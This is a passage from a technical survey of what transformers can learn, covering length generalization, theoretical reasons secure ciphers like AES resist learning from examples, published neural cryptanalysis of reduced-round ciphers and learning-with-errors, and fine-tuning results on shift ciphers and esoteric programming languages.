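Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training examples are long enough, but it doesn't give that length. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived the first numerical bounds on it for transformers with one or two layers, under some extra assumptions. Yang and colleagues then showed that no general formula for that length is possible.

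Yang and colleagues assumed ideal conditions for the learner. It is given the right answer for every string of up to N symbols, along with the maximum size of the C-RASP program that produces the answers, and it fits all the answers perfectly. N is large enough if any two programs up to that size that give different answers for some string also do so for a string of at most N symbols. They proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient N for every program size, even if the programs correspond to transformers with only two layers.

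For any equation in whole numbers, the proof constructs a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string represents a solution. For example, a string can represent 3 × 2 = 6 with three xs followed by two blocks of three zs, separated by markers, and the program can check the size of each block by counting. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, as would a program that always answers no. If we could compute N, we could find out whether a given equation has a solution by trying all strings up to that length. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

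The result rules out a general formula, but a particular cipher may still need only short examples. If we know that a Vigenère keyword has at most m letters, messages of 2m letters are enough to tell any two keywords apart. However, a network can also represent many rules that aren't Vigenère ciphers, and some of these may match the right one on much longer messages.

The proof also assumes that the network doesn't round numbers inside attention. For real networks, which do round, Yang and colleagues found a bound that can be computed but grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a one-layer network with p bits of precision can check whether a text contains at least 2ᵖ copies of a letter, so testing it only on texts shorter than 2ᵖ letters would never show that it can answer yes.

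Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length of the training examples trades off against their number. Their bound is for networks with fixed precision and no position vectors, trained on N random strings of up to K symbols. On longer strings, the share of wrong answers is at most

B / (N · a(K))

Here B depends mainly on the size of the network and the size of the rule it has to learn. If the alphabet has s symbols, a(K) is the probability of rolling a particular number at least C times in K rolls of an s-sided die. C is the length by which any difference between the network and the correct rule must have appeared.

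With two symbols and C = 10, a(K) is zero for K below 10, so the bound guarantees nothing however many examples there are. At K = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024. At K = 20 it is about 0.59, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed about 600-fold. Increasing the length further helps little, because a(K) can't exceed 1.

Henry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained in the ordinary way. One task was to detect whether a string contained all 15 symbols of an alphabet, and the test strings were five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings could work much better than many short ones. The bounds are too loose to give realistic numbers for a particular model, but they suggest that someone who fine-tunes a model on a cipher should include long messages instead of just adding more short ones.

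Even when a C-RASP program exists, it can also be too long for training to find. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a limited form of parity that accepts a string if the number of a's is even and no more than 2k. For any fixed k, a program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), but the list grows with k. A program that only checks whether there are more than k a's is much shorter, since it can write k in binary. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size.

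They trained the same four-layer transformer on both tasks and tested it on strings two to three times as long as those in training. It determined whether a string had more than k a's with at least 93.8 percent accuracy for every k up to 64. On the limited parity task, accuracy was near perfect for k = 2 but fell to 93.1 percent for k = 4, 84.2 percent for k = 8 and 74.2 percent for k = 64. These scores probably overstate how well the network computes parity, because it could reject many strings just for having too many a's.

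A C-RASP program can also decode autokey messages if we limit their length, but the program gets longer as the limit rises.

### Labels, position signals and the order of writing

A task that has no short program can gain one when the text is written in a different form. Zhou and colleagues put a label before each digit, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then match digits by their labels instead of calculating positions. They also had it write the answer from the last digit to the first. After writing 1 for 4 + 7, the network can detect the carry because 1 is smaller than 4, so the next digit is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

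With both changes, most networks trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole number. No network trained with labels alone could handle these long carries until the researchers made them much more common in the training data.

Labels should help with reversal too, although this is an inference. If RETTEL appears as aR bE cT dT eE fL, a model can write f and its letter, then e and its letter, and so on back to a. It only has to know which label comes before each one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses similar markers, called signpost tokens, with a version of C-RASP that lets the set of tokens grow. Programs in that version have the same kind of idealized guarantee.

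When the answer is reversed or the text is labelled, the model still does the calculation internally, because it writes no intermediate results. But the reversed answer also serves as a record of the carry, and a model trained with labels learns to encode labelled text, which isn't quite the original task.

A different position signal can help without changing the text. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) used a signal called Hard-ALiBi, which limits some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gives the others no position information. This helps a network keep its place while copying, because it can search for the last several symbols it wrote, and a run of several symbols is much less likely to occur twice than a single symbol. Any calculation that relies on this signal still happens in the weights. However, the developers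 of a pretrained model have already chosen its position signal, so ordinary fine-tuning has to use that one.

### Looped layers

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. For parity, each pass can shift the string by one place and combine the next bit with the answer so far, so a string of n bits takes n passes. In training, they gave the network the final answer and the number of passes to use, but not the intermediate answers.

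After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, the looped network computed parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40 bits. It also copied strings made up of two symbols and added binary numbers almost perfectly when they were ten places longer than the training length. Ordinary transformers failed at that length, even though they had 20 times as many layers as the looped block. The researchers supplied the number of passes during testing, but stopping where the network's predictions were most confident also worked well.

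A looped network calculates internally, without writing out steps. It avoids the limits of a fixed-depth transformer because it runs more layers on longer inputs. Fine-tuning an ordinary chatbot changes its weights but doesn't add loops, so these results don't show what a chatbot could learn through fine-tuning.

### Turing Programs

Hou and colleagues instead had the network write out its state after every step. They modelled the format on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In this format, called a Turing Program, each line copies the previous one with a few small changes. To add 4324 and 139, for example, the network first writes 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j mark the 4 and 9 as used, and the brackets contain the carry, 1, and the result so far, 3. The next line is 43c+1d(0,63), and the network continues until it reaches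 4463.

The researchers combined this format with Hard-ALiBi in a transformer with 150 million weights, which they trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. The model added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy. It multiplied them by a one-digit number with 97.1 percent accuracy and by a three-digit number with 96.8 percent accuracy.

In a test of whether the method works more generally, networks trained on ten randomly generated Turing machines predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But the test measured only single steps, and errors accumulate over a full run. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a network would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

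Zhou and colleagues had already used a shorter written record for parity, in which the network noted after each 1 whether the count so far was odd or even. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were then perfectly accurate on 50 bits, as were all of those trained on up to 40. But networks were worse at finding the most common symbol in a string with the written steps Zhou and colleagues tried than without them, because those steps were harder to produce than the answer.

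The network writes out its steps, so none of this is in-weights computation. Copying the whole state at every step takes on the order of n² tokens for an input of length n. An autokey decoder needs only n, because the plain text it writes already serves as the record.

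## Why a strong cipher cannot be learned from examples

With a strong cipher such as AES, training fails even on messages of the length the network trained on. Suppose we choose a secret key, encrypt a billion random blocks with it, and fine-tune a model on the results. If AES is as secure as cryptographers believe, the model will do about as well as chance on each bit of a new block. People have built networks by hand that compute AES, so suitable weights exist, but training on the examples doesn't find them.

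### Predicting a cipher would expose it

The argument has three premises:

1. Without the key, no feasible procedure can tell a secure cipher from a random function by looking at inputs and outputs.
2. Training a network on examples and testing it on new ones is a feasible procedure.
3. Nobody can predict a random function's output for a new input better than by guessing.

Suppose a network could learn to predict 60 percent of the bits correctly on new blocks. We could then use it to test a sealed box that contains either the cipher with an unknown key or a random function. We would collect examples from the box, train the network on them, and check its predictions for 1,000 new bits. It would get about 600 right if the box contained the cipher, but about 500, give or take 16, if it contained a random function. We could therefore identify what was in the box from the score, which contradicts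 the first premise.

This argument holds for any network design, including a model with more layers, one that writes out its reasoning, and one that can run programs. Having read the AES specification doesn't help the model either, because the first premise already allows the procedure to know everything except the key.

"Feasible" has to mean a definite amount of computation here. The fastest known attacks on AES with a 128-bit key need nearly as much computation as trying all 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) keys, which is far more than any training run uses.

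*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces the argument to the 1980s. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had just introduced pseudorandom functions, and Leslie Valiant pointed out that no efficient algorithm could learn them. This holds even if the learner can choose which inputs to see encrypted.

Two examples are enough to determine a 128-bit key, because two encrypted blocks give 256 bits of evidence and a wrong key has almost no chance of fitting both. But finding the key at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years.

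A function can seem random in everyday use without meeting the first premise. The permuted generators that Tao and Barkeshli studied are an example. Their transformers predicted the output of small versions, in some cases on tasks that no published attack had solved.

### Examples that anyone can make

Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can create any number of decryption examples by encrypting her own messages and pairing each ciphertext with the original message. If a network could learn decryption from these examples, she could use it to read messages other people encrypted with the same public key.

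RSA works this way. In a toy version, the public rule is to cube a number and keep the remainder after dividing by 55. Cubing 7 gives 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. To decrypt, the receiver raises 13 to the 27th power and again keeps the remainder, which gives 7. Anyone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can work out the exponent 27. In real RSA, the number used in place of 55 is too large to factor, so the decryption exponent stays secret.

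Kearns and Valiant also showed that a shallow circuit can compute the unlearnable function. Suppose each input contains 13 and its 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers modulo 55, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption only requires multiplying 31, 36, 4 and 13 and taking the remainder. This avoids the long chain of squarings, and a constant-depth circuit of majority gates can do the remaining arithmetic. The extra powers don't make the private key easier to find, because anyone can compute them without it. Circuits of the kind that describe a transformer's forward pass can therefore compute functions that no efficient method can learn, provided that RSA is secure.

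Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved similar results for even simpler functions. They assumed that some generators produce random-looking bits even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can learn every three-layer ReLU network, even when the inputs are normally distributed. The assumption also implies that no efficient learner can learn every finite-state machine well enough to do even slightly better than guessing on random strings.

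These results concern the hardest functions of each kind. Many networks and state machines are easy to learn, including the 19 machines that transformers learned to track when they were given the correct state after every symbol.

### Memorised blocks and one-time pads

A network can learn any cipher whose blocks are small enough. An eight-bit block has only 256 possible values, and a network trained on all of them can store the outputs. This doesn't conflict with the argument, because the network could memorise a random function of eight bits just as well. With 128-bit blocks, a training set of 10^15 examples would cover about one input in 3 × 10^23.

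Real text repeats itself, which can make a model seem more successful than it is. If a sender encrypts every 16-character block separately with the same key, the opening "Dear Sir or Mada" always gives the same ciphertext. A model can memorise that ciphertext and reproduce it in new correspondence without learning anything about other blocks. Counter mode avoids this because its keystream doesn't repeat. A fair test of a fine-tuned model has to use blocks absent from the training data.

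The one-time pad is a more puzzling case, because it is perfectly secure but very easy to compute. The sender adds a random key to the message letter by letter, as in a Vigenère cipher, but the key is as long as the message and the sender never reuses any part of it. The key QKXBMR turns LETTER into BOQUQI, and the key JKODMP turns SECRET into the same ciphertext. Every six-letter word has a key that produces BOQUQI, and all keys are equally likely, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the message.

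A transformer can learn the one-time pad cipher from examples if it receives the pad with each message, since it only has to add two letters at a time. It could also memorise a long pad in its weights if trained on the pad's text. But it can't learn the unused part of a pad from encrypted messages, because each example reveals only the part used to encrypt it, which a careful sender never uses again. If the sender reuses the pad, the pad becomes a Vigenère keyword, which the network can learn.

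A secure cipher can be simple. Its pseudorandomness prevents a model from predicting its output without the key, but a model that has the key may still be able to carry out its steps.

AES's security doesn't imply that training will fail if every example includes its own key, because the network then has to learn a public algorithm. The same is true if the examples include the values after each round, which reveal information about the key. In both cases, success depends on how well gradient descent can find the algorithm.

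### Security as a conjecture

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Servedio explains why every result showing that this kind of function can't be learned needs an unproved assumption. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits a set of examples whenever one exists. With enough examples, this circuit would also predict new outputs well, so any function with a small circuit would be learnable. A proof that some of these functions can't be learned would therefore prove that P and NP differ.

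Confidence in a particular scheme's security comes mostly from years of failed attacks, and a new attack can overturn it. SIKE, a proposed method for agreeing on secret keys, had survived more than four years of public review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

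If someone found a fast attack on AES, the first premise would be false and the argument would no longer apply. Even then, ordinary fine-tuning might not be able to learn AES, because training might fail to discover the attack.

### No credit for partial answers

Gradient training can fail even on a function that provides no secrecy, such as parity. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when an odd number of bits 1, 2 and 3 are 1, and the network has to discover which bits matter. A network that has found bits 1 and 2 but not bit 3 is right only when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. A network that has found none of the bits is also right half the time, so training gets no signal of progress.

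The gradient shows this more precisely. Let y be the correct answer, written as 1 or −1, let p be the network's prediction, and let w be one of its weights. If E stands for an average over all inputs, the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to w is

2·E[p · ∂p/∂w] − 2·E[y · ∂p/∂w]

Only the second term depends on the correct answers. With n input bits, there are 2ⁿ sets of bits that could matter, each with its own parity function. Any two of these functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For this reason, ∂p/∂w can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. Averaged over all 2ⁿ parities, the square of E[y · ∂p/∂w] is

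E[(∂p/∂w)²] / 2ⁿ

For n = 30 bits, the squared signal is about a billionth of E[(∂p/∂w)²]. Choosing N training examples at random adds noise whose square is roughly 1/N of E[(∂p/∂w)²], so the signal stands out from the noise only when N approaches 2ⁿ.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) derives a general bound of this type for any family of functions in which the outputs for two different inputs are almost independent when we pick a function at random. A secure cipher with a random key behaves this way. For such a family, the gradient is nearly the same whichever function is the target, so it can't guide training towards the right one.

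A weak gradient doesn't make a function secure, though. Linear algebra can find the bits that define an unknown parity from slightly more than n examples, if the answers contain no errors. Daniely and Vardi also note that limits on ordinary gradient descent don't necessarily apply to stochastic gradient descent, which developers use in practice, because it uses individual examples. The argument from pseudorandomness applies to both kinds of gradient descent.

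### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

The full parity of a string, which depends on every bit, is difficult for transformers in a further way. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit changes that would change its output. Averaged over all strings of 100 bits, it is:

- 1 for reporting the first bit
- about 8 for majority
- about 50 for a random function
- 100 for parity.

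AES resembles a random function. Each output bit changes for about half of the 128 possible single-bit changes to the input block, so the average sensitivity of each output bit is about 64.

Attention computes averages, so high sensitivity is hard to achieve. If a network averages 100 bits with equal weights, changing one bit shifts the result by 0.01. To compute parity, later steps have to magnify this difference enough to reverse the answer, which also magnifies small errors in the weights.

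Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose that a transformer answers 1 or −1, and we change its weights by a small random amount. However small the change, on long enough inputs the average squared change in its output is at least

(average sensitivity) / n − a small term

where n is the input length and the small term shrinks as the network's vectors get longer. For parity, the fraction is 1, which is as large a change as if the network answered 0 every time. For majority, it approaches 0 as inputs get longer. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, since almost any nearby setting computes something else. In training experiments, longer inputs made the solutions much sharper for parity but not for majority.

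For a random function, the fraction is one half, so the theorem suggests that cipher-like functions have sharp solutions too. It doesn't prove this for AES, because the theorem is about inputs that keep getting longer and AES blocks always have 128 bits.

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can only compute functions whose average sensitivity grows no faster than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Parity's average sensitivity is n, so it needs at least two layers. Majority's average sensitivity is just within the limit, and one layer can compute it.

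Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied when training should succeed. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities over sets of those bits. They considered an idealised learner biased toward small weights and flat solutions, and derived an upper limit on its error on new inputs. This limit rises with the number of parities in the sum and the number of bits in each. With 8,192 training examples, the limit was low enough to be informative for a sum of ten parities of two bits each.

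For the parity of a whole string, the limit grows exponentially with length if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out its steps. When the limit is high, the theory doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but it doesn't prove that training will fail either. The same is true for ciphers, since a random function of 128 bits is a sum of about 2^128 parities.

### Networks trained to imitate DES and AES

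Researchers have often trained networks on examples encrypted with a fixed key to predict the ciphertext of new messages. Some reported success even with full-strength ciphers. In 2012, Mohammed Alani reported that networks had learned DES, an older standard, from about 2,000 examples, and Triple DES, its stronger successor, from about 4,000. Xiao, Hao and Yao could not reproduce these results in *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019).

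In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys. The networks correctly predicted about 66 percent of bits after 65,536 examples and 98 percent after about a million. The researchers explain that each output bit in this test depended on only 15 bits of the input. Those 15 bits have 32,768 possible combinations, so a million examples cover each one about 30 times.

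They explain results on DES with few rounds in the same way. Each of the 16 rounds of DES changes only half of the block. After one round, each output bit depends on at most seven input bits, and the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained got 99.7 percent of bits right. After two rounds, half of the output bits still depend on about seven input bits each, but the others depend on up to 43. A network could therefore score 75 percent by learning the easy half and guessing the rest, but the actual score was about 60 percent.

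Bellini and colleagues calculated that after two rounds of AES, each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 input bits. A network that is not given this information has to learn which bits matter as well as what they do. To measure how hard this is, the researchers trained small networks on random functions with the same proportion of irrelevant bits.

| Relevant bits | Irrelevant bits | Examples needed, each used once | Examples needed, with reuse |
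|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 25,650 | 195 |
| 6 | 18 | 52,652 | 1,663 |
| 8 | 24 | 194,385 | 9,927 |
| 10 | 30 | 2,097,056 | 424,209 |

The network had to reach 100 percent accuracy if it used each example once, or 90 percent if it could reuse examples. Bellini and colleagues extended the trend to 32 relevant bits and estimated that two-round AES would take 2^64 examples (roughly 10^19) for 95 percent accuracy and 2^67 (roughly 10^20) for 100 percent.

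The estimate was tested on a toy AES with 48-bit blocks, in which each output bit depends on 12 input bits after two rounds. The trend predicted that about 17 million examples would be enough. A network with a single, very wide hidden layer, trained on that many examples, predicted one output bit with 99.6 percent accuracy.

The estimate is probably too high for real AES. It extends a trend from 10 relevant bits to 32 and treats AES as a random function of those bits. But each output bit after two rounds comes from only five lookups in the AES byte table, and a network that learned this structure might need far fewer examples. Someone who can choose the inputs can also easily find the relevant bits by changing one bit at a time and seeing whether the output changes. A table with a row for every setting of those bits would have 2^32 rows, or about 4.3 billion, which is large but feasible.

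None of these shortcuts works on the full cipher, whose ten rounds make every output bit depend on all 128 input bits. *Cryptanalysis and improvement of multimodal data encryption by machine-learning-based system* (2024) concludes that networks can imitate toy ciphers but not practical ones.

Later research has mostly given networks an easier task. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a network to judge whether two ciphertexts from Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds, came from messages with a particular difference or were random. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) describes how Gohr used a network that worked for eight rounds to recover the key of an 11-round version.

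The attack guesses part of the key for the last rounds, undoes those rounds, and checks whether the network detects the pattern. It therefore relies on human knowledge of how the cipher works, unlike training on input-output pairs alone. According to the review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026), networks of this type sometimes outperform older methods but don't work on ciphers with all their rounds.

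### Learning with errors

Transformers have made the most progress on learning with errors, the problem behind several new encryption standards. The secret is a list s of n numbers. Each example consists of a random list a and the number

b = a·s + e, modulo q

where a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and e is a small random error. Suppose that q is 20, the secret is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a is (5, 12, 9, 3). The sum is 12 + 9 = 21, and an error of 1 makes it 22, so b is 2. Without the errors, linear algebra would find the secret quickly.

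Researchers attack the problem by training a transformer to predict b from a, using many examples with the same secret. If its predictions become better than guessing, the researchers can recover the secret by adding q/2 to one entry of a at a time and checking whether the prediction shifts. In the example, adding 10 to the second entry shifts the prediction by 10, so the second number in the secret is 1. Adding 10 to the first entry does not change the prediction, so the first number is 0.

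Takhanov calculated how much the gradient would vary with the secret if every secret were equally likely. At sizes used in practice, this variance is at most about 10^−800, far too small for training to detect. Successful attacks therefore use easier secrets and easier inputs.

The secrets are sparse, meaning most entries are zero. To get easier inputs, researchers combine the original examples using lattice reduction, which finds combinations with small entries. Smaller entries make the sum wrap around the modulus less often, and in Takhanov's analysis they also allow a stronger gradient. But lattice reduction shrinks only some columns. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from "cruel bits", the nonzero entries in the secret that line up with unreduced columns.

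*SALSA* (2022), the first of these attacks, didn't use lattice reduction. It recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, three of them nonzero. Only 341,376 binary secrets with 128 entries fit that description, few enough to try one by one. Later versions added lattice reduction but could still recover at most three cruel bits.

Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) raised this to eight in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. They used more examples, repeated them during training, and found a better way to recover the easy part of the secret afterwards.

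For comparison, the earlier paper *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with five sets of reduced examples. It tested SALSA and a rival attack, Cool and Cruel, which tries all the likely values of the cruel bits and finds the rest with regression. The table shows the largest number of nonzero entries each attack recovered in secrets made of 0s and 1s.

| Entries in the secret | Bits in the modulus | Benchmark: SALSA | Benchmark: Cool and Cruel | Alfarano and colleagues |
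|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | – | – | 14 |
| 256 | 20 | 33 | 22 | 70 |
| 512 | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 512 | 28 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 512 | 41 | 63 | 60 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 5 | 6 | – |

A larger modulus makes the attack easier because lattice reduction works on more columns. For secrets that also contain −1s, Alfarano and colleagues recovered 12, 55, 10 and 75 nonzero entries in the four settings they tested.

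These are the best results, and some secrets of the same size have too many cruel bits for the attack to recover. With 256-entry secrets and a 20-bit modulus, the attack would find an estimated 98 percent of secrets with 33 nonzero entries and 38 percent of those with 70.

The difficulty rises quickly without lattice reduction. With 64 entries and a 20-bit modulus, a million examples were enough to find three nonzero entries. Finding six with errors took 50 million examples, each used 20 times. Larger networks, tested up to 12 layers, didn't help. Repeating the data did, but the researchers measured this effect in detail for only one secret. Lattice reduction took by far the most computation, about 40 million processor hours for the largest dataset, while training a network took about five days on one graphics processor.

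It is unclear how much further this approach can go. Shafran's *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* examines whether gradient-based attacks are fundamentally weaker than traditional ones, and Saxena and colleagues cite it as an argument that they are not.

Deployed encryption is still well beyond these results. The smallest version of Kyber, a US standard based on a variant of the problem, uses a 12-bit modulus (3,329) and a secret with 512 entries from −3 to 3, about 350 of them nonzero. In the benchmark setting with 512 entries and a 12-bit modulus, both attacks recovered secrets of 0s and 1s with at most six nonzero entries.

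## What pretraining and worked steps add to fine-tuning

Most exact results about what transformers can learn come from small networks trained from scratch on one task, whereas fine-tuning a chatbot starts from weights already trained on a large amount of text. Some limits apply regardless of the starting weights. No fixed-depth transformer can compute functions outside TC0 in one pass, and if AES is secure, no feasible training method can learn it from inputs and outputs alone. Within those limits, pretraining affects how easily fine-tuning finds a solution. The training data also matters, especially whether the examples include the intermediate steps of a calculation.

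### Common shifts and rare shifts

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 and other models of the time decoded shift ciphers much more accurately at a shift of 13, which is common on the web, than at a shift of 12. A model that had learned shift ciphers as a general rule would do equally well at both. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) extended the test to all 25 shifts. The best models did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on the rest. Asking them to write out the decoding one letter at a time improved their accuracy significantly.

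These three shifts differ from the others in more than frequency. Shifts of 1 and 3 require little counting, and ROT13 is its own inverse, so every example of encoding is also an example of decoding. But Guo and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of cipher, with models reasoning better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data.

Training a model to reason in writing narrows the gap between shifts of 12 and 13 but doesn't close it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the shift-cipher tests on an early version of o1. It decoded both shifts about equally well when the hidden message was likely English text, but did better at 13 when the message was less likely. It also wrote far more reasoning for a shift of 12, even where its accuracy was the same. o1 decoded 92 percent of the most predictable messages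 and 47 percent of the least predictable ones.

In 2026, *Strategy-Induct* tested a method that generates written instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. The instructions helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes Z. But at a shift of 10, they made Llama 3.1 405B more accurate and GPT-4o less accurate. These models seem to have learned how a shift works but applied the rule inconsistently.

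Fine-tuning can make a rare cipher familiar to a model, but Guo and colleagues found that the ability to reason in a cipher improves only slowly as fine-tuning data grows.

### The same problems in unfamiliar programming languages

Similarly, a model can know how to solve a programming problem and still be unable to write the solution in a strange notation. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short problems to solve in each of five esoteric languages, invented mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that operate on a tape of numbers, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompts included full documentation for the language.

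The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2 percent, reached with up to five attempts and error messages after each. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points. With or without these examples, no model solved the problem of writing a Caesar cipher in any of the esoteric languages.

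Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to a lack of training data. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace. In the rarer languages, most of the models' programs broke the rules of the language and didn't run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of them ran but gave wrong answers. But the designers of these languages also made them hard to use on purpose, so the comparison with Python doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Models also did slightly better in Befunge-98, which has only 86 projects, than in Brainfuck.

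A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace where they could edit files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4, which had solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems without tools, now solved 79. In Whitespace it went from none to all 80. For Brainfuck, it usually wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers prohibited this, its score fell from 79 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code.

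Weaker models gained little from a written description of this strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Given a library of Python functions for building generators, Sonnet solved 64, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved only seven. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the comparison shows that much of a model's apparent skill with a strange notation can come from tools. A high score on a cipher is likewise weak evidence that a model computes it internally if the model could run code.

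### Which limits survive pretraining

Pretraining could also remove the limits on text length found in small networks. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this with copying and searching, which are basic operations for any cipher that moves letters around. They prompted Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion weights on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

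| Task | C-RASP program? | Large models, prompted | GPT-2, fine-tuned, on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Good | Perfect |
| Copy it backwards | Yes | Worse than forwards | Perfect |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Near perfect | Errors |
| Copy it backwards | No | Worse than forwards | Errors |
| Find the symbol next to the first X | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
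| Find the symbol next to the last X | No | Poor | Errors |

The large models were consistently better at copying forwards than backwards, although C-RASP predicts no difference. Veitsman and colleagues traced this to two kinds of attention head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy the symbol after it, while anti-induction heads copy the one before it. Ordinary text trains a model much more in forward copying. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and removed the gap. Disabling those heads in the fine-tuned model reduced its backward-copying accuracy to zero.

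Fine-tuning did not remove the limits that C-RASP predicts. The models generalized to strings twice as long on every task with a C-RASP program and made errors on every task without one. The proofs also show that copying backwards has a C-RASP program exactly when copying forwards does, so no C-RASP program can reverse a text with repeated letters. The restrictions on RASP-L only suggested this.

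These limits are easy to miss in a large model. The prompted models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly at lengths of up to 50 symbols. But when Veitsman and colleagues had them copy meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the models made small errors. Nearly all the errors began right after a token that had different successors elsewhere in the paragraph, where an induction head can't determine which successor to copy. A model writing out a long transposition cipher would probably make errors in the same places.

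The fine-tuning results come from a single model, small by current standards, and include only training runs that fitted the training data perfectly. A model trained on very long texts might also rarely be given a longer one. Pretraining clearly helps with particular skills, but there is no sign that it changes which rules carry over to longer texts.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank changes

Fang and Marks taught their model ROT13 by training small additions to its weights and leaving the original weights alone. The usual way to do this is low-rank fine-tuning, which replaces a weight matrix W with

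W + B·A

where A has only r rows and B has only r columns. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition can respond to only r different combinations of the numbers in its input.

We can calculate how this restriction affects a substitution cipher if each letter is one token and the model learns the cipher by rearranging the rows of its embedding matrix. ROT13 swaps A and N. If v is the difference between their rows, the swap adds v to one row and subtracts it from the other. Both changes are multiples of v, so the swap has rank 1. ROT13 consists of 13 such swaps and therefore needs rank 13. A shift of 3 moves all 26 letters in a single cycle, which generally needs rank 25. An arbitrary substitution on tens of thousands of tokens generally needs the full rank of the matrix, such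 as 4,096.

A rank of 16 is thus enough to store ROT13 in the embedding matrix, but not a shift of 3 or a large token table. Low-rank fine-tuning might still teach those ciphers, because a model can also do the conversion in its layers, as Fang and Marks's model does. The calculation doesn't show whether training would find the embedding solution.

Making only a low-rank change doesn't protect a model's other abilities either. After the rank-13 swap in both the embedding and output matrices, the model gives an English sentence the probability that the original model gave the same sentence in ROT13, so it has lost its ability to model ordinary English. To prevent this, the training examples have to include plain text, as Fang and Marks's did.

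### Learning from the steps

The argument that nobody can learn a secure cipher from examples assumes the learner sees only inputs and outputs. Intermediate supervision also shows the learner the correct intermediate values, so this assumption no longer holds. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1988 work by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan.

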